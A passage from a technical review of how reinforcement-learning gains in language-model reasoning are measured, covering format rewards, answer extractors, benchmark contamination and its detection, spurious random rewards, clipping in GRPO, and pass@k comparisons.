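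Du and colleagues also examined the model's internal activity with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates it into features that people can often interpret. The features that training strengthened most involved arithmetic operators, step breaks and answer delimiters. The researchers then strengthened these features in the starting model without training it. Its use of the answer format rose from 9% to 60%, and its strict score rose from 5.0% to 19.2%, compared with 17.5% for the model trained in the short run.

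### Training with a reward for format alone

Another approach is to reward only the format and measure how much of the usual gain remains. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, using Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which scored 36.0% on MATH-500 before training. In one version of the training, they rewarded the model whenever the checker could find an answer, right or wrong. With a single training problem, this raised the score to 65.4%, compared with 72.8% when the reward required a correct answer. With 1,209 problems, the scores were 65.0% and 73.6%. The format reward thus produced about 80% of the usual gain on MATH-500. In the single-problem runs, it produced about two thirds of the usual gain averaged over six mathematics benchmarks.

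That 80% is not the share of the gain due to format. Wang and colleagues also had a language model judge whether each response contained the correct answer, boxed or not. Over a single-problem run with the correctness reward, accuracy rose from 35.8% to 74.6% as measured by this judge and from 36.0% to 74.0% as measured by the usual extractor, so the format gain by Lyu's definition is about zero.

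The two results are compatible because a reward for format can teach a model to finish its responses. About 40% of the starting model's responses to MATH-500 ended in repetition, which can keep the model from reaching a final answer. A model that learns to stop and give an answer will get more questions right, even if its mathematics is no better. Lyu's method counts this as a gain in answers. In a pilot with a different prompt, the fixed extractor found no answer in 45% of a starting model's responses, and the format share was only 31%. When it found an answer, the starting model was right 55.8% of the time and the trained model 56.7%. Evaluators should therefore report separately how often each model gives an answer.

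Models that already follow instructions have less to gain from a format reward. Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues tested one on six instruction-tuned models and five benchmarks in *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025). It added less than 5 points in 26 of the 30 cases. Three of the four larger gains were on GPQA, the only multiple-choice benchmark. Their method, which rewards a model for being confident in its predictions, usually did better. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on MATH-500, the format reward raised the score from 76.2% to 77.4%, while the confidence reward raised it to 82.3%. They use this comparison to argue that better formatting doesn't fully explain their gains. The control is useful, but on every benchmark except GSM8K, the models trained on the test questions, without the answers.

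A format reward can also sharply reduce accuracy. In a small experiment from June 2026, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct was trained on 100 GSM8K problems and rewarded only for using answer tags. The share of responses with the tags rose from 0.438 to 1.000, while accuracy fell from 0.228 to 0.025. A reward that combined format with accuracy raised both. Each result comes from a single training run, so the exact numbers may not hold up, but they show why a high rate of correct formatting shouldn't be taken as evidence of accuracy.

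### Adapting both models before the test

Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, try to remove differences in familiarity by training every model on the test format before comparing them. Each model first trains with reinforcement learning on one question with a known answer. It then trains on the test questions without their answers, and receives a reward when its answer matches the most common answer among its own samples.

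Before this adaptation, models fine-tuned from Qwen2.5-Math-7B outscored it by an average of 27 points. Afterwards the gap almost vanished. On MATH-500, the gap between a Llama model with 3 billion parameters and its trained version fell from 49.4 points to 5.75. Models distilled from DeepSeek's R1 kept a consistent lead, so the procedure doesn't make all models equal.

Wang and Heckel conclude that many reported gains reflect familiarity with the task more than better reasoning. Their results support the narrower claim that the starting models can catch up with a little more training without answer keys. This extra training is itself reinforcement learning on mathematics, and it could improve more than format. In a check for adaptation to particular test questions, the models scored about as well on 250 MATH-500 questions they hadn't practised on as on 250 they had. The scores from before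 this extra training come from the original papers, so a change in evaluation protocol may explain part of the narrower gap. The trained Llama model's score fell from 50.0% to 46.3%.

The adaptation can also go wrong. When Qwen2.5-1.5B was trained on a set of clinical cases without the question with a known answer, and only to agree with its own majority answer, it diagnosed appendicitis in 99.93% of its responses. Re-scoring stored outputs takes less compute and leaves the models unchanged, but it can't reveal an ability that a model never showed in its responses.

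### Why a format gain is not a reasoning gain

A response on a reasoning test counts as correct only if the model states the right answer and the extractor finds it. Training can raise the score by improving either one, so a higher score alone doesn't show that the model works out the right answer more often. The format gain is the part of the increase that disappears when evaluators use the same rules to read both models' stated answers. To that extent, the starting model's answers were already just as good, so the format gain is not evidence of better reasoning.

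This argument's weak point is its assumption that the same rules treat both models equally. In a pilot on Llama-3.1-8B, training moved answers out of the places covered by Lyu's fixed extractor, and the measured score fell by 19 points over 100 questions. But among the answers the extractor could read, the trained model was right 75.5% of the time and the starting model 73.8%. Lyu therefore includes a comparison only if the extractor can read a similar share of each model's answers.

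The argument also doesn't show that the remaining gain comes from better reasoning. Some of the 4.0 points left in Lyu's main result could come from responses that the starting model failed to finish, or from lucky guesses among the options.

Following a requested format is a real skill. Software that passes a model's answer to another program may fail if the answer is in the wrong place, so users reasonably prefer a model that gets this right. That is a good reason to report format compliance as a separate result. A score labelled "science questions" should not rise because a model has learned to put its answers in a box.

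Training may also teach the model a habit of using one format, which is less useful than the ability to follow format requests. Chang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B to put its answers in a box and then asked it to put them after four hash marks instead. Before training, it complied in 95.45% of responses. Compliance fell by 35, 70, 36 and 74 percentage points in four of the five training runs and rose by 2.5 points in the other. In the four runs where it fell, nearly all the noncompliant responses used the box. A test of whether a model can follow format requests should therefore include at least one format that the training didn't reward.

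### Re-scoring stored outputs

An evaluator who has kept both models' responses can measure the format gain without running either model again. The main decision is which second extractor to use. Recall is the fraction of correct responses that an extractor credits, and precision is the fraction of credited responses that really are correct. Together they determine the score:

$$\text{score} = \text{accuracy} \times \frac{\text{recall}}{\text{precision}}$$

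The June 2026 experiment shows how much answer format can affect a score. A judge model found 140 of 500 responses correct, or 28.0%. An extractor that read only the answer tags had a precision of 0.957 but a recall of 0.314, giving a score of 9.2%. Taking the last number in the response had a precision of 0.962 and a recall of 0.914, giving 26.6%. Accepting any response that contained the correct number raised recall to 0.964 but lowered precision to 0.703, giving 38.4%. If training had only taught the model to use the tags, raising the first extractor's recall to 0.95, its score would have risen from 9.2% to about 28% with no increase in correct answers.

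These rates can change during training, so the evaluator should check a sample of responses from both models. Lyu recommends naming the extractor behind every reported score and stating how often it finds an answer in the starting model's responses. The evaluator can also re-score all the outputs with a second extractor that recognizes the answer formats both models use, and report both gains. If the gains differ a lot, or if the second extractor finds answers far more often in one model's responses, someone should read a sample of the responses without knowing which model wrote them.

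## Test questions seen in training, and gains from random rewards

A model that saw a test question during training may answer it from memory. Popular benchmark questions are on public websites and in code repositories, often with worked solutions, and pretraining datasets include much of the web. Neither a matched protocol nor a second answer extractor will detect memorization, because the remembered answer is still correct.

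Contamination raises a model's score, but it can push the reported gain either way. Suppose the training data contained a share $c$ of the test questions, and reinforcement learning then changes accuracy by $\Delta_{\text{seen}}$ on those questions and by $\Delta_{\text{new}}$ on the others. The gain is

$$G = c\,\Delta_{\text{seen}} + (1-c)\,\Delta_{\text{new}}$$

If the starting model already gives every answer it remembers, $\Delta_{\text{seen}}$ is near zero and contamination shrinks the gain. If reinforcement learning brings out remembered answers that the starting model did not give, contamination enlarges the gain.

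### Pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement-learning prompts

A test question can appear in three stages of training. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the question's text and any solution printed with it. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to reproduce a particular worked response, often one that a stronger model wrote. In reinforcement learning, the question is only a prompt. The model writes its own responses, and the correct answer affects training only through the reward.

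Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, compared fine-tuning and reinforcement learning by contaminating models on purpose. They added half the questions from each of six benchmarks to the training data of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The model averaged 38.4% after fine-tuning on clean reasoning examples. It averaged 47.2%, 8.8 points more, when the fine-tuning data also included the test questions with responses from a stronger reasoning model.

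Using test questions as reinforcement-learning prompts had much less effect. After clean fine-tuning, a short GRPO run that included the test questions ended at 39.7%, while the same run on clean questions ended at 40.5%. For Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the contaminated run scored 2.2 points higher. In Wang and Heckel's check on MATH-500, models likewise did about as well on questions they hadn't trained on as on those they had. Neither result covers the long runs that commercial developers can carry out, in which the same question may come up many times.

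### Completing a question from its opening

Outsiders rarely have a model's pretraining data, so they have to test for contamination through the model's behaviour. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) cut off each benchmark question partway through and let the model continue. They used no chat template and always took the most likely next token. In one example, the prompt ends after "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". Qwen2.5-7B supplies the rest of the original problem, which concerns perfect powers and the number $2^{24}$, and then gives the correct answer, 7. Llama-3.1-8B makes up a different problem, about divisors.

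The table gives the percentage of questions whose last 40% each model reproduced exactly from the first 60%.

| Test | Questions | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 54.6 | 21.2 | 3.8 |
| AMC | 83 | 42.2 | 33.7 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 20.0 | 13.3 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Minerva | 272 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 100 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

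Qwen2.5-Math-7B also answered 53.6% of the MATH-500 questions correctly when given only 60% of each question's text, compared with 2.4% for Llama. On LiveMathBench, whose questions appeared after Qwen2.5's release, Qwen scored 2.0% and Llama 1.0%. Most problems can't be solved from a fragment, so these results are strong evidence that Qwen's pretraining data contained MATH-500 questions together with their answers.

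The probe needs a newer test and a second model for comparison, because some endings are easy to guess. AIME problems, for example, often end with a stock request, such as to find $m+n$. Given 80% of each AIME 2025 problem, Llama completed the text of 10% of them exactly and Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 17%, although both models predate the contest. A low score is weaker evidence than a high one, because a model may have trained on a question and benefited from it without being able to recite it word for word.

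### A test with no published questions

If Qwen's gains on MATH-500 come from memorization, rewards that carry no information about correctness should not improve its results on questions it hasn't memorized. To test this, Wu and colleagues wrote a program that generates arithmetic expressions from whole numbers up to 100 and the fractions, squares and cubes built from them. It produced 20 sets of 1,000 problems, with one to 20 calculation steps. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 five-step or ten-step problems and tested it on 300 others.

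Correct rewards raised performance steadily, until the model's ordinary responses beat the best of 16 attempts by the starting model. Random rewards produced small, unstable improvements on five-step problems that faded on ten-step ones. Rewarding wrong answers and penalising right ones made performance collapse. Wu and colleagues conclude that contamination explains the success of random rewards on MATH-500.

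That conclusion goes further than the experiment. The answers are long decimals, which the model almost never gets exactly right, so the "correct" reward had to give partial credit:

$$r = 1 - 0.5\min(|a-b|,\,1) - 0.5\min\!\left(\frac{|a-b|}{|b|+\epsilon},\,1\right)$$

Here $a$ is the model's answer, $b$ is the true one, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If the true answer is 8586.0004, an answer of 8586 earns almost 1 and an answer of 8590 earns about 0.5. The random reward was still 0 or 1 with equal probability. Besides being new to the model, long arithmetic is a different kind of task from competition mathematics. A habit that helps with word problems, such as setting the solution out as a program, may not help much with a chain of ten divisions and cubes. Random rewards could fail here because the model has no useful habit to strengthen, whether or not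 it remembers MATH-500.

### How reinforcement learning hides the evidence

Most contamination detectors measure some form of confidence. A model tends to assign higher probability to its responses when it has trained on the question, so a detector scores each question by the model's confidence and flags those with high scores. The usual measure of a detector is the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), the chance that a randomly chosen seen question scores higher than a randomly chosen unseen one. A detector that guesses at random has an AUROC of 50%.

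Wang and colleagues tried ten detectors on their contaminated Qwen model. Half did little better than guessing from the start, averaging between 49.6% and 55.8%. Three detectors based on the probabilities of the response's tokens averaged 73.4%. The best detector, LiRA, reached 89.1%, but it requires data resembling the training set. After GRPO training on clean questions, the three probability-based detectors fell to an average of 58.3%, and LiRA fell to 80.1%. After a longer run of 156 steps, which is still short by current standards, the three probability-based detectors were close to guessing.

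Having seen the test questions still raised the model's score after GRPO. The model averaged 45.6%, which Wang and colleagues compare with 38.4% for the clean fine-tuned model, an inflation of 7.1 points. But only the contaminated model in that comparison had been through reinforcement learning. Relative to the clean model after the same GRPO stage, the inflation is 5.0 points, which is smaller than the original 8.8 but still larger than many of the improvements that papers report.

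The cause appears to be clipping, a safety limit built into GRPO. The training program usually makes several updates from one batch of sampled responses, and it tracks how far each token's probability has moved since the batch began:

$$\rho = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(\text{token})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(\text{token})}$$

Once $\rho$ is outside the range from $1-\varepsilon$ to $1+\varepsilon$, clipping blocks any update that would push it further out. The value of $\varepsilon$ is commonly 0.2. Wang and colleagues trained models with and without clipping. The AUROC of one probability detector fell from 75.5% before reinforcement learning to 61.3% after ordinary GRPO, but only to 73.3% after GRPO without clipping. After a simpler method that trains the model on its own correct responses, the AUROC was 57.6% with clipping and 74.4% without it.

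Their explanation, derived for a simplified setting, is that correct responses to unseen questions vary more in probability and include more flukes. Clipping limits the influence of the flukes, so the update depends mainly on ordinary correct responses. The model's confidence on unseen questions has more room to rise, and the gap between seen and unseen questions that detectors rely on closes. Extra fine-tuning on clean examples did not close the gap.

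Detection can fail even without later reinforcement learning. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned finished reasoning models on test questions, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model distilled from DeepSeek's R1 rose from 48.4% to 60.1%. Even LiRA averaged only 60.4% over the four models they contaminated this way. The models also became more confident on similar unseen questions, which suggests they learned something general from the test questions rather than only memorizing them. A clean result from these detectors is therefore weak evidence that a released reasoning model is uncontaminated. Wang and colleagues ask developers to publish intermediate versions, since contamination from fine-tuning is easiest to find before reinforcement learning begins.

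Gwak, Kwak and colleagues (2026), in *LaRA*, instead use the model's internal representations to detect questions that served as reinforcement-learning prompts. For each question, they generate similar ones, then blank out a key piece of information in all of them. At every layer, they measure how much the representation shifts when the information is removed, whether it shifts in the same direction as for the similar questions, and how much it varies when they reword the blanked question. They expect the representation of a memorised question to shift more when information is missing and to vary less with rewording. The final score averages how far these measurements deviate from the pattern on known clean questions.

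LaRA, the method from Gwak and colleagues, reached an AUROC of 0.80 on the LIMR model, 0.63 on Eurus and 0.54 on an Olmo model. Two older detectors did better on Eurus, at 0.70 and 0.68. With the threshold set to wrongly flag 5% of untrained questions, LaRA caught 46% of the trained questions in LIMR but only 4% in Olmo, which is no better than flagging at random. Each figure is based on 30 trained and 30 untrained questions, which gives the AUROCs a standard error of roughly 0.06 to 0.08, so LaRA is clearly above chance only on LIMR. The trained questions come from each model's training set, while the untrained ones all come from AIME 2026, so the score may partly reflect differences between the two sources. LaRA also requires access to the model's internals, which rules out most commercial models.

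### Gains from a coin toss

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Spurious Rewards* that Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved with almost any reward. They trained it with GRPO for 300 steps and tested it on MATH-500, where it started at 49.4%. Rewarding correct answers added 29.1 points (28.8 in an earlier draft). Rewarding only answers that matched a known wrong label added 24.1. Rewarding each response on a coin toss added 21.4, more than the 13.8 from rewarding format alone. The probability of a reward hardly mattered, since rewarding 70%, 30% or even 0.1% of responses at random eventually gave gains of 15 to 20 points.

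The effect was mostly limited to Qwen models. Shao and colleagues repeated the experiments on eight more models, and spurious rewards generally left the scores of Llama and OLMo models about the same or lowered them. The effect also shrank on new questions. On AIME 2024, random rewards added 10.2 points to Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score, compared with 15.3 for correct rewards. On AIME 2025, which is newer than all the models, the rewards that didn't use the answer key changed the score by −0.4 to +4.5 points, which is at most a little more than one problem on the 30-problem test.

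Something other than rewarding mostly right answers must explain why random rewards improve a fairly good model. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, so unrewarded responses receive a negative advantage. Coin tosses decide the rewards, so if most of the rewarded answers are right, most of the penalised ones are too. Averaged over the coin tosses, each response's advantage is exactly zero.

Part of the gain comes from a low starting point. *Spurious Rewards* is among the papers whose starting scores Chandak and colleagues question. The same model had scored 69.0% in Liu and colleagues' test when given only the question, and random rewards took it to 70.8%. In *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a post by Shao's group, an irrelevant prompt made of typesetters' filler text raised the MATH-500 score by 19.4 points over Qwen's default prompt. Meaningless text could therefore achieve most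 of what random training did. These results don't explain how random rewards could lead a model to the better behaviour, or why they rarely do so in other models.

### Clipping and the habit of writing code

In the February 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues argue that clipping gives training with random rewards its direction. Pushes up and down on a token's probability cancel out as long as the probability stays within the clipping range. Outside the range, the program ignores pushes that would move the probability further away and applies only those that would move it back.

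Wu and colleagues illustrate the consequence with two tokens and $\varepsilon = 0.2$. A token that starts with probability 0.5 has limits at 0.4 and 0.6, and training pushes it back when it crosses either one. A token that starts at 0.85 has an upper limit of 1.02, which no probability can reach, so it can cross only the lower limit, where training pushes it back up. Tokens that were already likely therefore become likelier, whatever the reward.

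This helps if the model's likely behaviour is also its most accurate. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its MATH-500 responses, although it could not run the code and had to predict the output itself. The responses with code were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the others. Training with random rewards raised the share of responses with code to as much as 95.6%. Across the different rewards, 58% of this model's average gain came from questions on which it switched from plain language to code.

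Shao and colleagues also changed the habit directly, by making the model begin its response with a sentence about solving the problem in Python. This raised its score from 49.4% to 64.4% without any training, and cut Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score from 36.8% to 15.2%. But code is only part of the explanation. When the researchers rewarded wrong answers only in responses without Python, the model still gained as much on MATH-500, though less on harder tests. They suggest the model may also have learned to repeat itself less.

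The evidence that clipping causes the change is weaker. Shao and colleagues removed clipping in three ways, and none of those runs reproduced the gain within 650 steps. With other seeds, though, accuracy without clipping rose or fell by chance. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, repeated the comparison several times and found that accuracy often improved without clipping and sometimes declined with it. In their runs on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, clipping never affected more than 0.2% of tokens.

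Chen and colleagues also calculate that the ordinary part of the update is typically at least about 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. This doesn't rule out clipping as the cause of the gains, because the ordinary part averages to zero under random rewards, and a small push that always goes the same way could still outweigh it over hundreds of steps. Their repeated runs are better evidence, and suggest that a gain doesn't require clipping and that single runs are a poor way to test whether it does.

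### Memorised answers

Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, argue that training with spurious rewards switches the model from reasoning to recall. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards for wrong answers and measured its perplexity as training progressed. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, so it is lower for text to which the model assigns higher probability. On MATH-500, the perplexity of the correct answers fell, while the perplexity of the full text, including the question, rose. In Llama and OLMo, both perplexities rose.

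Yan and colleagues then looked for the layers responsible by copying internal activations from the trained model into the starting model at chosen layers. Copying the output of the feed-forward blocks, which researchers often treat as a store of facts, recovered much of the trained model's accuracy up to layers 18 to 20, but the recovery dropped sharply at layer 21. In Llama, recovery stayed very low throughout. They also report that scaling particular neurons in these blocks can strengthen or suppress the gains on contaminated tests.

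These experiments show where the model changed, but the evidence linking those changes to memorization depends on how the researchers chose their examples. Yan and colleagues count a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. That definition includes any question the model newly gets right, even if the improvement came from neater working or from code. They also use Minerva to study contamination because its scores changed so much, yet when Wu and colleagues gave the model the first 60% of each question, it completed only one of the 272. Either this probe missed the contamination or spurious rewards can substantially change scores on a clean test. On LiveMathBench, which Yan and colleagues regard as clean, accuracy rose slightly, and the same questions improved under correct, wrong and random rewards. They attribute this to format and to abilities the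 model already had.

Clipping and memory can also work together. Wu and colleagues suggest that remembered answers already have high probability, so clipping makes them even more likely, and that the model gives them once it has learned the expected format in training. This fits the partial-question results and the small gains on AIME 2025, but it would not explain gains on problems written after the model was trained.

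### The strength of the starting model

Chen and colleagues think that strong models benefit because random rewards do them less harm. Suppose $n$ of the $G$ responses to a question are correct. A correct reward would give those $n$ responses a total of $n(1-n/G)$ above the group's mean. A coin toss falls short of that total, on average, by

$$\frac{n(G-n)}{G}$$

With 16 responses, the loss is 4 when 8 are correct and 1.75 when 14 are. The same calculation predicts that fluctuations shrink as accuracy rises above 50%, which matches the smoother training curves of strong models.

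However, the loss exactly equals the push towards correct answers that the correct reward would have given, so random rewards give an average push of zero, whether the model is strong or weak. The calculation explains why random training might do little harm to a strong model, but not why models would improve on average.

Chen and colleagues trained the R1-distilled Llama model with random rewards and no clipping, and its MATH-500 accuracy rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps. Around step 150, the run became unstable and performance dropped sharply. The same model also improved with clipping. The weaker Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not show similar gains, even though it comes from the family with the contaminated data. Random rewards can therefore help a model outside the Qwen family. However, the Llama result doesn't rule out memorization of test questions, because Chen and colleagues state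 that both the model's base and its teacher show contamination on MATH-500.

### Gains on newly generated problems

The best evidence against the idea that contamination alone explains the gains from random rewards comes from *Probe with Participation Trophies*, which used synthetic arithmetic word problems. It mainly studied OLMo-2-7B. The Allen Institute for AI released versions of this model saved throughout pretraining and mid-training, a later stage with more curated and task-focused text. The researchers trained each of these versions several times, for 500 steps each time, with correct or random rewards.

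Early in pretraining, neither correct nor random rewards helped. At the end of pretraining, correct rewards added an average of 79.5 points to a starting accuracy of 2.5%, while random rewards added 4.3. After just 5 billion tokens of mid-training, random rewards added an average of 26.8 points to a starting accuracy of 13.5%. Memorised test answers can't explain that gain, because the problems were new.

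The paper describes the difference between versions as one of reachability, the best performance that further training can be expected to attain from a given starting point:

$$\text{Reach}_B(\theta_0) = \sup_{\mathcal{A}} \; \mathbb{E}\big[J(\mathcal{A}_B(\theta_0))\big]$$

Here $\theta_0$ is the starting model's parameters, $B$ is the training budget, $\mathcal{A}$ is any permitted training procedure, and $J$ is the score on the task. The average is over random seeds. Models with equal starting scores can differ greatly in reachability. For example, two OLMo versions both began at 3.5%, but their best runs with correct rewards reached 8.5% and 55%.

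In an experiment that bears directly on Chen and colleagues' account, the researchers recorded a set of responses, assigned random rewards once, and trained two OLMo versions on the same data. When the end-of-pretraining version had written the responses, it gained 0.6 points on average and the mid-training version gained 4.5. When the mid-training version had written them, the gains were 2.9 and 13.7, respectively. Both versions saw the same wrong answers rewarded by chance, so the number of such rewards can't explain the difference between their gains.

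In another experiment, the researchers replaced every training question with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a maths problem, show the reasoning and put the answer on a marked line. One version's accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. When they removed the instruction too, accuracy never rose above 23%. The training contained no problem to solve or remember, so the model probably learned a more reliable way of responding. The researchers suggest that the change could be no more than a better decoding strategy.

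Reachability describes the gains more than it explains them, since saying that a model improves because further training can reach a better score mostly restates the result. The average gains are also unstable. Four of the eight runs produced the 26.8-point average, and across 12 mid-training versions the average ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points, exceeding 10 at only three. The highest single runs are impressive, but identifying them requires the correct answers, which random rewards are supposed to make unnecessary. Even when the test problems are new, the model may well have practiced the same type of problem in task-focused mid-training text.

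Gupta and Joshi regard the question as open, because the studies differ in prompts, clipping and models. The OLMo results show that memorised test answers can't be the only cause of the gains, but they probably contribute to Qwen's gain on MATH-500. Qwen can recite half the questions in that test, and its gain there is much larger than on AIME 2025. Clipping may help strengthen a habit, but some runs improve without it. In the successful cases, the starting model could already do much better than its measured score, as the prompt experiments on Qwen show most directly.

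### What a random-reward run can show

The version of *Spurious Rewards* presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026 recommends spurious rewards as a control. A researcher who proposes a new reward would also train the same model in the same way with rewards from a coin toss. If the random rewards produce most of the gain, the gain is not evidence that the new reward taught the model anything. On MATH-500, a new reward that raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 20 points would have done no better than random rewards.

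The random-reward control can't divide a gain into genuine and spurious parts. Correct rewards beat random ones by 7.7 points in Shao and colleagues' experiment, but the two runs took different paths. Under correct rewards, Qwen's use of code first rose and then fell as its plain-language answers improved. The 7.7-point difference is also uncertain. The choice of 500 questions gives it a standard error of about 2.7 points, before counting variation between training runs. Because random-reward runs vary so much, the control needs several seeds and an average that includes the failed runs.

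Training with random rewards tests only whether the information in the reward mattered. A gain doesn't prove contamination, as the OLMo results show. The absence of a gain doesn't prove that the test is clean, because correct rewards might bring out remembered answers that random rewards don't. It also doesn't show that correct rewards created a new ability, since they could be strengthening something the model already did occasionally.

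### New, generated and private tests

In February 2026 OpenAI withdrew its support for SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark in which models repair faults in open-source software. According to Epoch AI's September 2026 page on the benchmark, OpenAI did so because models had seen some of the problems in training and many of the tests it audited rejected correct solutions. The two faults make each other worse, because a test that accepts only the original programmer's fix gives an advantage to a model that remembers that fix over one that works out a different but equally good repair.

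New questions are the most direct replacement. A contest held after the starting model's data collection ended can't have been in its pretraining data, so comparing gains on old and new contests gives an estimate of the effect of memory. The estimate is rough because contests have few questions and differ in difficulty. Including a model that shows no sign of remembering the older contest helps to separate difficulty from memory. A new test stays clean only for models whose training data predates it, and data used in later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning can include the questions even when the pretraining data did not.

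A generator like Wu and colleagues' can produce as many questions as the evaluator wants at each level of difficulty, but the resulting test is narrow. Skill at long arithmetic is a poor guide to skill at geometry or programming. A developer can also train a model on thousands of problems from a public generator without ever seeing the ones in the test, and the model would then have practised the task without memorising an answer. Reworded versions of known questions keep more of the original variety, but they test whether a skill carries over, which is a somewhat different property.

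Private tests keep realistic questions out of public training data, but outsiders can't check the answer key for mistakes or see whether the questions resemble published ones, so they have to trust whoever holds the test. Each use can also make the test less secret, because an evaluator who tests a commercial model through its developer's servers sends the developer the questions. Even if nobody trains on them, a developer who submits many versions of a model and releases the one with the highest score has fitted the model to the test.

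## New abilities or more reliable use of old ones

Suppose a gain passes all the checks described so far, and the trained model does answer correctly more often. It may have learned to solve problems that the starting model could not solve, or it may be more reliable on problems that the starting model solved only occasionally. Either change raises a single-attempt score, so researchers tell them apart by letting both models try each problem many times.

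### What pass@k measures

pass@k is the probability that at least one of $k$ sampled answers to a question is correct. If a model solves problem $i$ with probability $p_i$ per attempt, its score over $N$ problems is

$$\text{pass@}k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[1-(1-p_i)^k\big]$$

The evaluator doesn't know $p_i$ and has to estimate each term from samples. The standard method samples $n$ answers, where $n$ is at least $k$, counts the $c$ correct ones and computes

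$$1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the share of possible groups of $k$ answers, chosen from the $n$, that contain no correct answer. If one of four answers is correct, three of the six possible pairs contain no correct answer, so the estimate of pass@2 is 0.5. Putting the observed rate of 1/4 into the first formula would give 0.44. That shortcut is too low on average, while the standard estimator is unbiased, meaning its average over many repetitions equals the true value.

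Pass@$k$ with a large $k$ distinguishes models that rarely succeed from models that almost never do. A model with a 1% chance of success per attempt has a 92% chance of at least one correct answer in 256 attempts, while a model with a 0.01% chance has only a 2.5% chance. Both would almost always fail on a single attempt. Pass@256 is much less useful for comparing higher success rates, since it is above 99.99% whether the model succeeds on 5% or 95% of attempts.

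### The argument for sharpening

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used pass@k to argue that rule-based training only makes a model more likely to give answers it could already produce. They compared trained models with their starting models on mathematics, programming and visual problems, with up to 1,024 answers per problem. The trained models scored higher at $k=1$, but the starting models overtook them as $k$ rose into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a starting model with 32 billion parameters scored about 9 points higher than its trained version at $k=128$.

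The argument from these curves to sharpening assumes that pass@k at large $k$ shows which problems a model can solve. If so, the starting model can solve more problems than the trained one, and the trained model's lead at $k=1$ must come from more consistently solving problems the starting model could already solve.

An average could still hide some newly solved problems, so Yue and colleagues compared which problems each model solved. On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. Its trained version solved 19, all among those 23. In a stretch of about 50 programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the starting model had missed. Yue and colleagues also found that the starting model assigns low perplexity to the trained model's responses, so it could plausibly have written them. In contrast, a model distilled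 from DeepSeek's R1 by training on its solutions scored higher than its starting model at every $k$.

Some of the paper's own results fit the argument less well. The table shows Qwen2.5-7B's scores, as percentages, over one GRPO run on problems from Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level questions.

| Training steps | Omni-MATH test, pass@1 | Omni-MATH test, pass@256 | MATH-500, pass@1 | MATH-500, pass@256 |
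|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

After 150 steps, single-attempt accuracy (pass@1) had more than doubled on both tests, while pass@256 had changed by a point or less. On Omni-MATH, most of the drop in pass@256 came later, when further training added little to pass@1. Models trained with the five other algorithms that Yue and colleagues tried also beat the starting model at $k=256$ on MATH-500, by 0.2 to 1.2 points. Whether the starting model overtakes the trained one therefore depends on the test and on how long training continues.

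### Lucky answers and useful reliability

Lucky guesses weaken the premise about large $k$. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guesses uniformly has a 63% chance of guessing the right one at least once in 1,000 attempts, and would "solve" about 19 of the 30 problems. Luck also favours the starting model, because a model that gives many different answers is more likely to guess the right one than a trained model that keeps repeating the same wrong answer.

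Yue and colleagues anticipated this objection and read the working behind rare correct answers. On GSM8K, each model had 25 problems that it solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. They found at least one valid solution for 24 of the starting model's problems and 23 of the trained model's. On AIME 2024, after removing problems that the starting model could sometimes answer without any working, they found valid solutions for five of the starting model's six problems and four of the trained model's six. The starting model also overtakes the trained model on programming problems, where a guess is very unlikely to pass a full set of unit tests. Luck therefore can't explain the whole effect, although the AIME check covers only about a dozen cases.

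Judging whether a model's reasoning is correct is also hard. Yue and colleagues print two responses from the starting model as examples of correct reasoning, but one of them, about the items owned by a town's residents, contains two arithmetic errors. It adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, then gives 437 plus twice 234 as 805 instead of 905. The errors cancel, so the response reaches the right answer, 73. Its final equation is sound, but a stricter reader would say it reached the answer by luck. A stricter measure, CoT-pass@k, counts a correct answer only if the steps leading to it are also valid.

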